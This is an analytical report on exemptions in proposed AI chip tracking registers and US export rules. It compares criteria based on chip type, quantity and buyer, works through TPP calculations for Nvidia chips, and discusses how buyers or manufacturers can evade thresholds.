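# When to stop tracking an AI chip: exemptions by chip type, quantity and buyer

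## What tracking AI chips means and why some buyers might be exempt

AI chips are processors that do the huge number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. A tracking regime is a set of rules under which someone records a chip's owner, location or user after it leaves the factory, which goes further than a check at the border. A chip register is the database that holds these records.

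The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way to establish where exported chips are. It had not become law by mid-November 2026, when the Senate was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Some tracking already happens by contract. At the end of that month, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a data centre holds and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, but it sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking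 ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

Many of these chips, and gaming cards close to them in power, go to people who play games, render films or run scientific simulations. A system that tracked every such sale would hold records on millions of households. Its designers therefore have to write exemptions, which are rules that free a chip, a sale or a buyer from some or all tracking duties. Exemptions can depend on the type of chip, the quantity or the buyer.

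### What a tracking regime records

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the most complete version of tracking, which follows each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. The manufacturer starts the record with the chip's model and an identifier, usually a serial number.

At the first sale, the register needs to record the buyer's name and, if the buyer is a company, its beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Both buyer and seller should confirm the sale, because a seller alone could report one that never happened. Each resale requires the same step, but the parties may never have dealt with the register before, and they have less to lose than a manufacturer if they ignore it.

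Rental is harder to record, since the chip stays where it is and only the user changes. Cloud companies already keep much of the necessary information for billing, including the chip type and each customer's hours (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). But each company's records cover only its own customers, and a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several others. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, extended its controls to rental, saying that remote access through third countries could otherwise undo the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Exporters now have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

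The last entry is disposal, when an owner reports that a chip has been destroyed, lost or stolen. Without such reports, the register keeps listing chips that no longer exist. A false report is worse, because it lets a working chip go untracked.

### Two purposes of tracking

One purpose of tracking AI chips is to catch diversion, which is the movement of a chip to an unauthorised user or country. Chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and inspections abroad.

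These methods detect some of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

A register would help by connecting a chip that turns up in the wrong place with its last recorded owner. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Gigabyte's own sales records led to the first customer, and a register is meant to show later owners as well. A location check can show where a chip is but not where it should be, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining such checks with a central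 register.

Tracking can also show who could train a dangerous AI model. That depends on how much computing power a single owner or user controls, regardless of the country or whether anyone broke an export rule. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an international AI agreement must be under control. Far too little is known about who owns AI chips to achieve this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no publicly known owner. The count excludes consumer graphics cards, and they leave open whether such cards could also be used to break an agreement.

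Whether a small purchase matters depends on the purpose of tracking. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, inside larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks. Each of these chips is a failure of export control, but 56 chips are too few to matter much for training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the chip stock of xAI, one large American developer, is about as large as the total number of smuggled chips. An exemption for small purchases is therefore easier to defend when the concern is frontier training than when it is export control.

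### Why one chip has several uses

Drawing a game scene means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once. Rendering a film frame is similar work at higher quality. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, also mostly do simple arithmetic in parallel, so graphics processors suit them well. Modern gaming cards also contain circuits designed for neural networks, which games use to sharpen the picture.

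Data-centre chips, which are processors designed or marketed for data centres, are used for climate modelling, molecular simulation and financial modelling as well as AI, so the hardware alone does not show what a buyer intends to do with it. Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish these other uses from AI training.

An H100 still differs from a gaming card in ways that matter when thousands of chips train one model together. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and fast links to neighbouring chips. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the range it launched in January 2025, has 32 gigabytes and no equivalent link. A cluster of gaming cards can do AI work, but it loses more of its theoretical computing power to moving data.

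### Measuring a chip's power

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits used for each value). Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale, because a chip can usually perform about twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones.

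For the H100 the calculation starts with a trap. The datasheet from Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version, the one that plugs into large AI servers. An asterisk marks this as a figure "with sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which many of the values are zero, which Nvidia says doubles the performance. TPP uses the ordinary, or dense, rate, so the figure has to be halved to 1,979. The engineer Glenn Lockwood's reference page gives almost exactly that, 1,978.9 (Lockwood lists both rates side by side). The result is:

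1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit rate gives the same answer, since 989.4 × 16 is 15,830. The H100 also comes as a slower PCIe card for ordinary servers, which reaches only about 12,100, so the name "H100" alone does not determine the number. As an outside check, BIS's November 2026 rule contains a limit of 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates with about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 TPP each.

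Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which looks close to the H100's 3,958. But the advertised figure counts 4-bit operations, again with sparsity. Halved for dense arithmetic it is 1,676, and:

1,676 × 4 = 6,704 TPP

So the gaming card has about 42% of the H100's power on paper, where a comparison of the headline figures would suggest 85%.

The other common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A thousand RTX 5090s, each performing about 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, make roughly 420 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. It is especially imperfect for gaming cards, which have less memory and slower connections.

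### Four meanings of "exempt"

Proposals use the word for at least four different arrangements:

- Never registered. The register has no entry for the chip. If investigators later find it in a smuggler's warehouse, they have only whatever the manufacturer and the shop kept for their own purposes.
- Registered and later released. The register follows the chip up to some event, such as a sale to a private person or the arrival of much faster models, and then stops.
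- Sale recorded without the buyer's name. The entry might hold the shop and an order number. An investigator with a reason to ask can get the rest from the shop.
- Registered with lighter checks. The buyer's name is in the register, but the buyer escapes some further duty, such as inspections or regular proof that the chip is still there.

Lighter checks save a private buyer paperwork but don't keep the buyer's name out of a database. Recording only an order number keeps the name out of the register, although the shop often has it on file anyway.

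An exemption from tracking is also separate from an exemption from export licensing, so a chip can need a licence but not be tracked after export. A licence permits a particular export. Applicants for the most powerful chips have to submit a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods, according to the regulation text reposted by CustomsMobile, but a licence does not in itself create a continuing record of who owns each chip.

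A buyer can also be exempt from needing a licence while its purchases remain on record. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Those exempt sales must still be reported, but sources differ on who must report them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the duty falls on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must report monthly.

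### The two errors

Any tracking threshold can miss a risky buyer or track a harmless one. Raising it spares more harmless buyers but also misses more risky ones, and lowering it does the opposite. A better criterion can reduce both errors.

How many diverted chips a generous threshold would miss depends on how smugglers work. In the list of alleged diversion cases compiled by Epoch AI, two companies' cases account for about 252,000 of some 282,000 H100-equivalents. One involves servers from the manufacturer Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that says it complies with export law. At the other end of the list is a college student with six chips. On these figures, ignoring very small purchases would miss few diverted chips.

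However, the list contains only cases that were discovered, and small ones are probably easier to hide. Reporters in China have also found dozens of sellers, many handling only dozens of chips each month. Epoch AI could not establish how much of their stock came from large operations and how much from many small ones. A published threshold would also encourage order splitting, where a buyer divides one purchase into several that each stay below the limit.

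### Five invented buyers

The buyers in this table are invented, so that different rules can be compared on the same purchases. The last column assumes that every data-centre chip is an H100 SXM and every gaming card an RTX 5090.

| Buyer | Purchase | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A: a private person | 1 gaming card | 0.4 |
| B: a university group | 8 data-centre chips | 8 |
| C: a rendering studio | 200 gaming cards | 85 |
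| D: a new company with undisclosed owners | 60 data-centre chips in each of ten orders in a year | 60 per order, 600 in the year |
| E: a reseller whose order a third party pays for | 3,000 gaming cards | 1,270 |

On paper, E's order contains about twice as much computing power as D buys in a year, although none of E's chips are data-centre chips. A rule that covers only data-centre chips would apply to B but not to E.

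D and E also show red flags, which are features of a sale that should prompt the seller to ask more before going ahead. D does not disclose its owners, and someone else pays E's bill. C, the rendering studio, shows neither red flag, but its single purchase is larger than any one of D's orders. If gaming cards count, a limit on computing power per order therefore cannot catch D without also catching C. To separate them, a rule has to add up D's orders over the year, treat the two kinds of chip differently, or depend on who the buyer is.

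## A proposed chip register that releases low-risk buyers

In May 2024 Adam Jones proposed a chip register that would exempt purchases based on a combination of chip type, quantity and buyer. An international non-profit, which he named the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD), would run the register to show who owns enough AI chips to train a highly capable model. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of processor on gaming cards and in most AI servers.) Jones wanted to exempt small purchases because tracking people who buy a card for games would create needless work and put their privacy at risk.

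The register would cover chips that could feasibly do a significant part of the training of a high-risk AI model. Jones accepts that this leaves borderline cases. One reason to include them is that it is easier to drop a chip from the register later than to find one that nobody recorded. But companies and governments will more readily accept a smaller scheme. Manufacturers can also design around a definition, as Nvidia did in 2023 when it built the H800 and H20 to stay within US export limits for China.

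Jones notes that a register of only high-end data-centre chips would leave out 99.99974% of all semiconductor chips. Most of those chips could never train a model, so the figure is little help in estimating how many graphics-card owners the scheme would affect.

Each owner would open an account and pass a know-your-customer check, which identifies the buyer and its beneficial owner. Owners would then report each transfer within about seven days, without repeating the check.

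### The three criteria

Jones would keep tracking chips that cost more than $40,000 and chips designed almost solely for AI. He says only one thing on quantity, which is that a purchase of thousands of consumer graphics cards might be in scope.

Gaming cards are worth counting. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* reports that Chinese actors already use US-designed ones for AI work and that export controls largely exempt them.

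"Thousands" may be too high a limit, though. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how many H100s it would take to repeat various training runs in a year at full capacity. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) would take 10, Google's PaLM (2022) would take 82, and a run of about 10^25 operations would take 314. Regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 operations as a point where closer scrutiny begins, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025). At 0.42 H100-equivalents each, about 750 RTX 5090s match the computing power of those 314 H100s on paper. A buyer would need more in practice because the 5090s have slower connections, but a limit of several thousand would still leave plenty of room for such a run.

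No quantity limit deals with every danger. In reply to a reader, Jones agreed that an individual might plausibly cause a catastrophe by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a new purpose), and he thought controls on computing power would probably not address this well.

For buyer information, Jones lists four things to look at:

- whether the buyer is an individual or a business
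- whether the buyer gives a cryptic or vague identity
- whether the method of payment is unusual
- whether the buyer has recently bought large amounts of memory, network cards or server motherboards.

The last item is useful because someone who wants to train a model on hundreds of cards has to house and connect them, while a gamer needs one motherboard and a modest amount of memory. But if a buyer gets the cards from one shop and the motherboards from another, neither shop sees the pattern. Spotting it would require pooling sales records for parts that the chip register doesn't otherwise cover. Jones suggests borrowing methods from anti-money-laundering rules, which also rely on sellers to notice unusual customers.

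### What remains after a release

When a chip goes to a low-risk buyer, the register records the transfer with some metadata, such as the retailer's order number, and then stops tracking the chip.

Suppose buyer A's gaming card turns up three years later at a company training a high-risk model. Investigators use the register to find the shop, and the shop uses the order number to identify A, whose name was never in the register. If A sold the card to a stranger for cash, investigators probably can't trace it any further. If the shop has deleted its old orders, they can't even identify A, so the scheme would need a minimum period for keeping order records.

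A dishonest shop could also invent low-risk buyers. Jones therefore wants audits wherever large numbers of chips leave the register, for example at big electronics retailers. Suppose that a retailer helps buyer E by booking 3,000 gaming cards as sales to 3,000 private people, and that it reports 100,000 low-risk sales in total. An auditor who checks *n* random orders then finds at least one false sale with probability:

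1 − 0.97^*n*

Seventy-six checks give the auditor a 90% chance of finding at least one false sale. If only 60 of the 100,000 sales were false, the auditor would need about 3,800 checks for the same chance. Audits of this kind are therefore better at detecting a large leak through one shop than many small leaks. They also depend on the auditor recognising a false sale, which is difficult when a real person bought the card on someone else's behalf, because that person will truthfully confirm the order.

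A high-risk buyer who acquires a released chip from a low-risk owner has to record the purchase, which returns the chip to the register. Jones puts the duty on the buyer because a large organisation is likely to have more resources and understand the register better than a private seller. That makes sense for a law-abiding company that buys second-hand cards, but a smuggler has a strong reason not to report the purchase, and the private seller has no duty that would reveal it. Someone who buys ten cards from each of 300 people may be the only person who knows that one buyer now holds 3,000.

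Jones also suggests a deposit to encourage honest records. The chip's developer would pay, say, 5% of the chip's cost, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly instalments. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. If a random check found a wrong entry, the owner would lose part of the deposit. If a deposit went unclaimed, the authorities would investigate the last known owner.

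The deposit works poorly with the exemption. A private buyer who claims the yearly instalments has to identify himself to the register, which defeats the purpose of release. If he doesn't claim them, his card looks like a missing one. Refunding the whole deposit at release would avoid both problems, but it would give a dishonest retailer a small reward for each false sale.

### Two ways to combine the criteria

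Jones expects the thresholds to combine chip type, quantity and buyer information, but he gives no formula. Two simple formulas lead to quite different registers. Under an any-one rule, a chip stays tracked if the purchase meets at least one criterion. Under a points rule, each criterion the purchase meets adds one point, and the chip stays tracked if the total is two or more.

The table shows the results of applying both rules to the five invented buyers. "Thousands" is taken to mean 1,000 cards or more, and C, the rendering studio, is assumed to have recently bought server motherboards and memory in bulk, because it needs machines to hold its 200 cards.

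| Buyer | Chip type | Quantity | Buyer information | Any-one rule | Points rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one gaming card | no | no | no | released | released |
| B: university, 8 data-centre chips | yes | no | no | tracked | released |
| C: studio, 200 gaming cards | no | no | yes | tracked | released |
| D: hidden owners, 600 data-centre chips in ten orders | yes | no | yes | tracked | tracked |
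| E: third party pays, 3,000 gaming cards | no | yes | yes | tracked | tracked |

Under the any-one rule, D gains nothing by splitting its orders, because the chip-type criterion has no minimum quantity. But the studio also stays in the register, only because it bought parts that any render farm needs. If being a business also counted as a warning sign, a company that bought one graphics card for a designer would stay in the register too.

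The points rule is easier to evade than the any-one rule, though it seems to sort the buyers better because it keeps only D and E. Both are one point away from release. If D names a plausible front person as its owner, it falls to one point, and 600 H100s a year leave the register. If E's backer sends E the money first, E can pay its own bill, and 3,000 gaming cards leave as well. Both buyers would give up far less this way than by buying fewer chips. Neither trick would work under the any-one rule, because D would still be tracked for its chip type and E for its quantity.

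The size of the trade-off depends on how accurate the criteria are. Suppose that each one wrongly flags 2% of harmless purchases and correctly flags 70% of risky ones, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison:

- Harmless purchases tracked under the any-one rule: 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%
- Harmless purchases tracked under the points rule: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%
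- Risky purchases missed under the any-one rule: 0.3³ = 2.7%
- Risky purchases missed under the points rule: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6%

Of a million harmless purchases, the any-one rule would keep about 59,000 in the register and the points rule about 1,200. But the points rule would miss eight times as many risky purchases. In practice, both rules would probably miss more than estimated, because a smuggler who is careful about one criterion is likely to be careful about the others.

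A mixed rule could do better than either. Data-centre chips would stay tracked whoever bought them. Gaming cards would stay tracked in very large orders, and in medium-sized orders where the buyer hides its owners or somebody else pays. This rule would keep tracking D and E, even after their easy evasions, and release A and C. It would also keep tracking the university group, but eight register entries are a small burden for it.

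### Price as a test

A price limit is the simplest of Jones's tests because a shop can apply it without measuring anything. On its own, though, a $40,000 limit would miss many restricted chips. Those that C4ADS found in Chinese university contracts were worth about $30,000 each on average.

Prices also fall while the chip keeps its computing power. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 new and loses a fifth of its price each year. Its price falls to $40,000 after one year and $25,600 after three. If the register applied the limit at every sale, many chips would leave the register at their first resale, just as they pass from the manufacturer's known customers to less familiar ones.

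Using each model's launch price would prevent this, but newer chips tend to offer more computing power for the money, so a future model could be stronger than an H100 and still cost less than $40,000. Chips inside a server also often have no separate price, and the seller can shift part of the cost to the casing or a support contract.

Jones considers a chip's design as well as its price, so a chip designed almost solely for AI stays tracked however little a used one costs. "Almost solely" is hard to judge, because data-centre chips have other uses too. A published list of chip models would remove the need to check prices or judge designs, as long as someone kept it up to date.

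### Disabled, old and rented chips

For very high-end chips, Jones also considers requiring that features used only for AI training be permanently disabled before release. He recognises that this could destroy capabilities with good uses elsewhere. He thinks the requirement would matter only if AI chips became practical for other work, such as 3D rendering, and he considers the chips of 2024 impractical for it.

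Shavit has a related idea for chips used in teaching and small-scale research, where monitoring would cost too much. These chips could have restricted connections to other chips, so that they could not join a large training run. He leaves open how an inspector would later confirm that the restriction had been in place. Slow connections are also becoming less of an obstacle to large-scale training. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which such training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models.

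Manufacturers have restricted chips through software before. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on the RTX 3060, a gaming card. Shavit cites a news story about Nvidia reinstating the limit, so it had evidently stopped working for a time. A register that released chips because of a software restriction would have to add them back if the restriction failed, and by then it would no longer have a record of who owned them.

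Old chips would also leave the register. Jones wants to reduce or end tracking for generations that are no longer useful for cutting-edge AI. This suits a register meant to detect frontier training, since the largest developers move on to newer hardware. But Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better training methods keep lowering the computing power needed for a given level of capability. So an old chip may become more useful for building a model that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier, even as the chip falls behind the frontier. For export control, a chip's age matters only if the government has also stopped restricting it.

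Rentals get a lighter rule similar to the one for sales. Cloud companies would report most rentals within seven days of their start, and the renter would link its OHGOOD account, much as people use one account to log in to another website. For a low-risk rental, the register might record only that it took place and some metadata. This would make it hard to add up a customer's small rentals. If a customer rents 50 chips from each of ten companies, a register without names would show ten unrelated low-risk rentals instead of 500 chips under one account. Keeping a pseudonymous account number in each entry would let OHGOOD add up the rentals without storing the customer's name.

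### Exemptions in other register proposals

OHGOOD builds on a chip-owner directory that Shavit proposed in 2023. The directory would let inspectors pick chips at random and check their logs for signs of a forbidden training run. It covers specialised data-centre chips but not gaming cards. Shavit considers it ethically unacceptable to police what people do on their own computers, and he accepts that the system will miss small-scale training as a result.

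Even for data-centre chips, Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they own a small fraction of the total. The exemption would then depend on everyone's combined purchases, which no shop can know when it makes a sale. A small fraction could also be many chips, since one-thousandth of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count is about 20,000. Spread over thousands of homes, these chips pose little risk, but someone who collected 314 H100s from among them could carry out the 10^25-operation run without appearing in the directory. He acknowledges that the more computing power goes unmonitored, the larger a training run must be for inspectors to detect it reliably.

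Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, evaluated an American register in April 2024, a few weeks before Jones published his proposal. BIS would run the register, which would cover "high-end AI chips". Registration at the factory would be fairly easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and the government would deal with only two or three companies. Enforcing the reporting of later transfers would be much harder. To cover sales between two foreign companies, the United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that expansion as American surveillance.

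The same difference in effort applies to OHGOOD's quantity criterion. Two or three manufacturers can register data-centre chips when they make them, but counting gaming cards per buyer requires reports from thousands of shops. For a register aimed at frontier training, collecting those reports may not be worthwhile for orders smaller than several hundred cards.

The chain-of-custody system that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025 would be stricter. Every AI chip above a certain computing threshold would get a cryptographic identifier when it was made, and a central register would record its owners, transfers, location and declared use. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe no exemption for small buyers, although they recognise that factories make millions of such chips a year and that many have civilian uses. Governments could block firmware updates for owners who broke the rules, and even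 cut off their electricity or internet access.

The burden on ordinary buyers would depend on the threshold, which the proposal does not specify. At 10,000 TPP, the register would cover both versions of the H100 but not the RTX 5090. At 6,000 TPP, someone who bought an RTX 5090 for gaming would have to register it and report the sale if they later sold it to a friend.

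## The line between data-centre chips and gaming cards in US export rules

US export rules already separate data-centre chips from gaming cards in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which lists goods whose export may need a licence. The entry does not create a chip register, but the Chip Security Act would use the same test, and any tracking regime that exempts chips by type would share the test's weaknesses.

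The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the entry's full text. The entry's thresholds still apply. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only a date, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), which summarises the November 2026 rule, still describes the main category by the same two measures.

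### How 3A090 sorts chips

The rules use two measures, TPP and performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density is 19.4.

Buyers could easily get around a limit on TPP alone by replacing each large chip with several small ones. A small chip made with the same technology has less TPP but a similar performance density, so a density limit still catches it. The density calculation counts only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

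| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with just under 4,800 TPP stays out of 3A090.a only if it spreads that processing power over more than 811 square millimetres, about the area of an H100. To stay out of 3A090.b as well, it needs about 3,000 square millimetres, which would make it very expensive. Below 1,600 TPP, density no longer matters. Ten chips just under that limit have about the same total TPP as an H100 and fall outside both categories, although a buyer who connects them loses some of their speed.

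Chips in either category need a licence for about 45 countries, according to Legal 500. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes it will refuse most applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but considers certain lower-performance chips for China case by case.

### One piece of silicon, two classifications

A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres falls under 3A090 only if it has at least 4,800 TPP, regardless of its performance density.

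Nvidia's L4, a small card for data-centre servers, and its RTX 4070, a gaming card that launched in 2023 at $599, use the same chip design, with an area of about 294 square millimetres. The L4 has about 1,940 TPP and a density of 6.6, and the RTX 4070 has about 1,860 TPP and a density of 6.3, so both exceed the thresholds of 1,600 and 5.92. But the L4 falls under 3A090.a, alongside the H100, while the RTX 4070 is outside 3A090 altogether. If the rules did not treat chips for markets other than data centres separately, Nvidia would need a licence to ship a mid-priced gaming card to many countries.

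Outsiders can apply the test using public information. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, has checked more than 900 AI chip products for their total processing performance (TPP), their performance density and whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It notes that an ordinary central processor would also need a licence if it exceeded the performance thresholds.

Because of the "or" in "designed or marketed", a company cannot reclassify a data-centre chip as a gaming chip just by advertising it to gamers. When both products contain the same silicon, an inspector cannot tell them apart by the chip's design and has to look at the rest of the card and at how the company sells it.

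Companies that make or package advanced chips have to classify them before anyone has advertised them, so they have to presume that each one is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption with performance figures from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised or, in some cases, by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The RTX 4070's chip has about 36 billion, so even a mid-priced gaming chip depends on the designer's figures.

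The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers based in, or owned from, countries that BIS considers risky, according to National Law Review (2026). It also affects designers elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Presuming that a chip is restricted makes false labels less useful, but it also means honest designers have to prove what they make.

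### Notification for high-end gaming cards

In October 2023, BIS added a procedure for gaming cards above 4,800 TPP. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described an exemption for chips in consumer applications and a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips".

Under this procedure, the exporter tells BIS about a planned shipment 25 days in advance instead of applying for a licence. BIS can then allow the shipment or require a licence. Exporters can also use the procedure for data-centre chips in the weaker category, 3A090.b. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) called these products a "gray zone" that BIS might restrict later.

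In April 2024 BIS split the procedure into two licence exceptions. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* explains that Notified Advanced Computing still requires notification, while Advanced Computing Authorized covers the transactions that had never required it. The second exception applies to certain exports to listed countries that are not under an arms embargo and, according to JD Supra, to transfers inside China. Neither exception overrides the separate sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

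A distributor who sends RTX 5090s to China has to notify BIS, but a Chinese wholesaler who resells them to a Chinese AI company generally does not. BIS therefore has a record of the shipment across the border but not of the later sales through which someone could build up a large stock. The notification would be a poor substitute for a chip register, even for the few cards it covers.

Both gaming-card exceptions appear to have survived the November 2026 rule, since neither is on National Law Review's list of the licence exceptions that BIS removed with it. That rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that also had exceptions for gaming chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*.

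However, the new rule makes most licence exceptions unavailable for the five countries it added, including Singapore. National Law Review says several remain but names only one, which concerns chip manufacturing. A distributor supplying RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore would therefore have to check whether any of the other remaining exceptions applies.

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies, with no exceptions unless BIS states otherwise. About 1,800 RTX 5090s reach that limit. For these data centres, how the buyer uses the card matters more than the market Nvidia designed it for. But the control covers only chips already included in 3A090, so it does not apply to gaming cards below 4,800 TPP, regardless of quantity.

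### Testing the RTX 4090 and its successors

The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card when it launched in October 2022. Nvidia advertises it at 1,321 trillion AI operations per second, an 8-bit figure that includes sparsity. Halving it gives a dense rate of about 660.6 trillion, so:

660.6 × 8 = 5,285 TPP

Because the card is for gaming, only the total processing performance threshold of 4,800 applies to it. The card exceeds that threshold and falls under 3A090.a, but an exporter can send it to China after notifying the US government instead of obtaining a licence.

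Nvidia chose to redesign the card for China. At the end of 2023 it released the RTX 4090 D, which has 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384. If everything else stays the same, its TPP is:

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 = 4,707 TPP

That is 2% below the line. The RTX 4090 D therefore needs no notification, even though it keeps 89% of the original card's TPP.

The same thing happened with the next generation. The RTX 5090, at 6,704 TPP, is well above the line. Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D for China, with an advertised 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Halving that figure for dense arithmetic and multiplying it by four gives 4,750 TPP, 1% below the line.

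| Card | TPP | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, notification for China |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, notification for China |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | outside 3A090 |

All four cards have a density above 5.92. If Nvidia had sold the two Chinese versions for data centres, both would have fallen under 3A090.a.

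TPP also makes gaming cards look stronger for training than they are, because the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest value a chip reaches at any bit length. Training software often multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results at 32-bit precision to limit rounding errors. The H100 does this at full speed, but the RTX 5090 does it at half speed, about 209.5 trillion operations per second. Multiplied by 16, that is 3,352, or 21% of the H100's figure instead of 42%. A regime aimed at large training runs could use this lower number, which would leave today's gaming cards well below the threshold. Running finished models tolerates lower precision, so the official figure is a better guide for that use.

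### Data-centre chips built to fit the rules

Nvidia had already designed data-centre chips around the export rules. The October 2022 version covered a chip only if it had both high computing power and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H100's connection runs at 900. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which has the same computing power for AI but a connection that runs at 400. The slower connection did not prevent the training of large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

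In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old definition with two simpler categories, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The H800 fell under 3A090.a because it had as much total processing performance (TPP) as the H100.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 2,368 TPP, just below the 2,400 threshold for one part of 3A090.b. The other part starts at 1,600 TPP but requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is only 2.9 because its piece of silicon is as large as the H100's. The H20 therefore fell outside every category, although it was plainly a data-centre chip.

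The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it has more memory and reads it faster. How fast a chip runs a large language model often depends more on how fast it can read the model from memory than on how fast it can calculate, so the H20 was much closer to an H100 for that work than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence for China, without changing the thresholds in 3A090.

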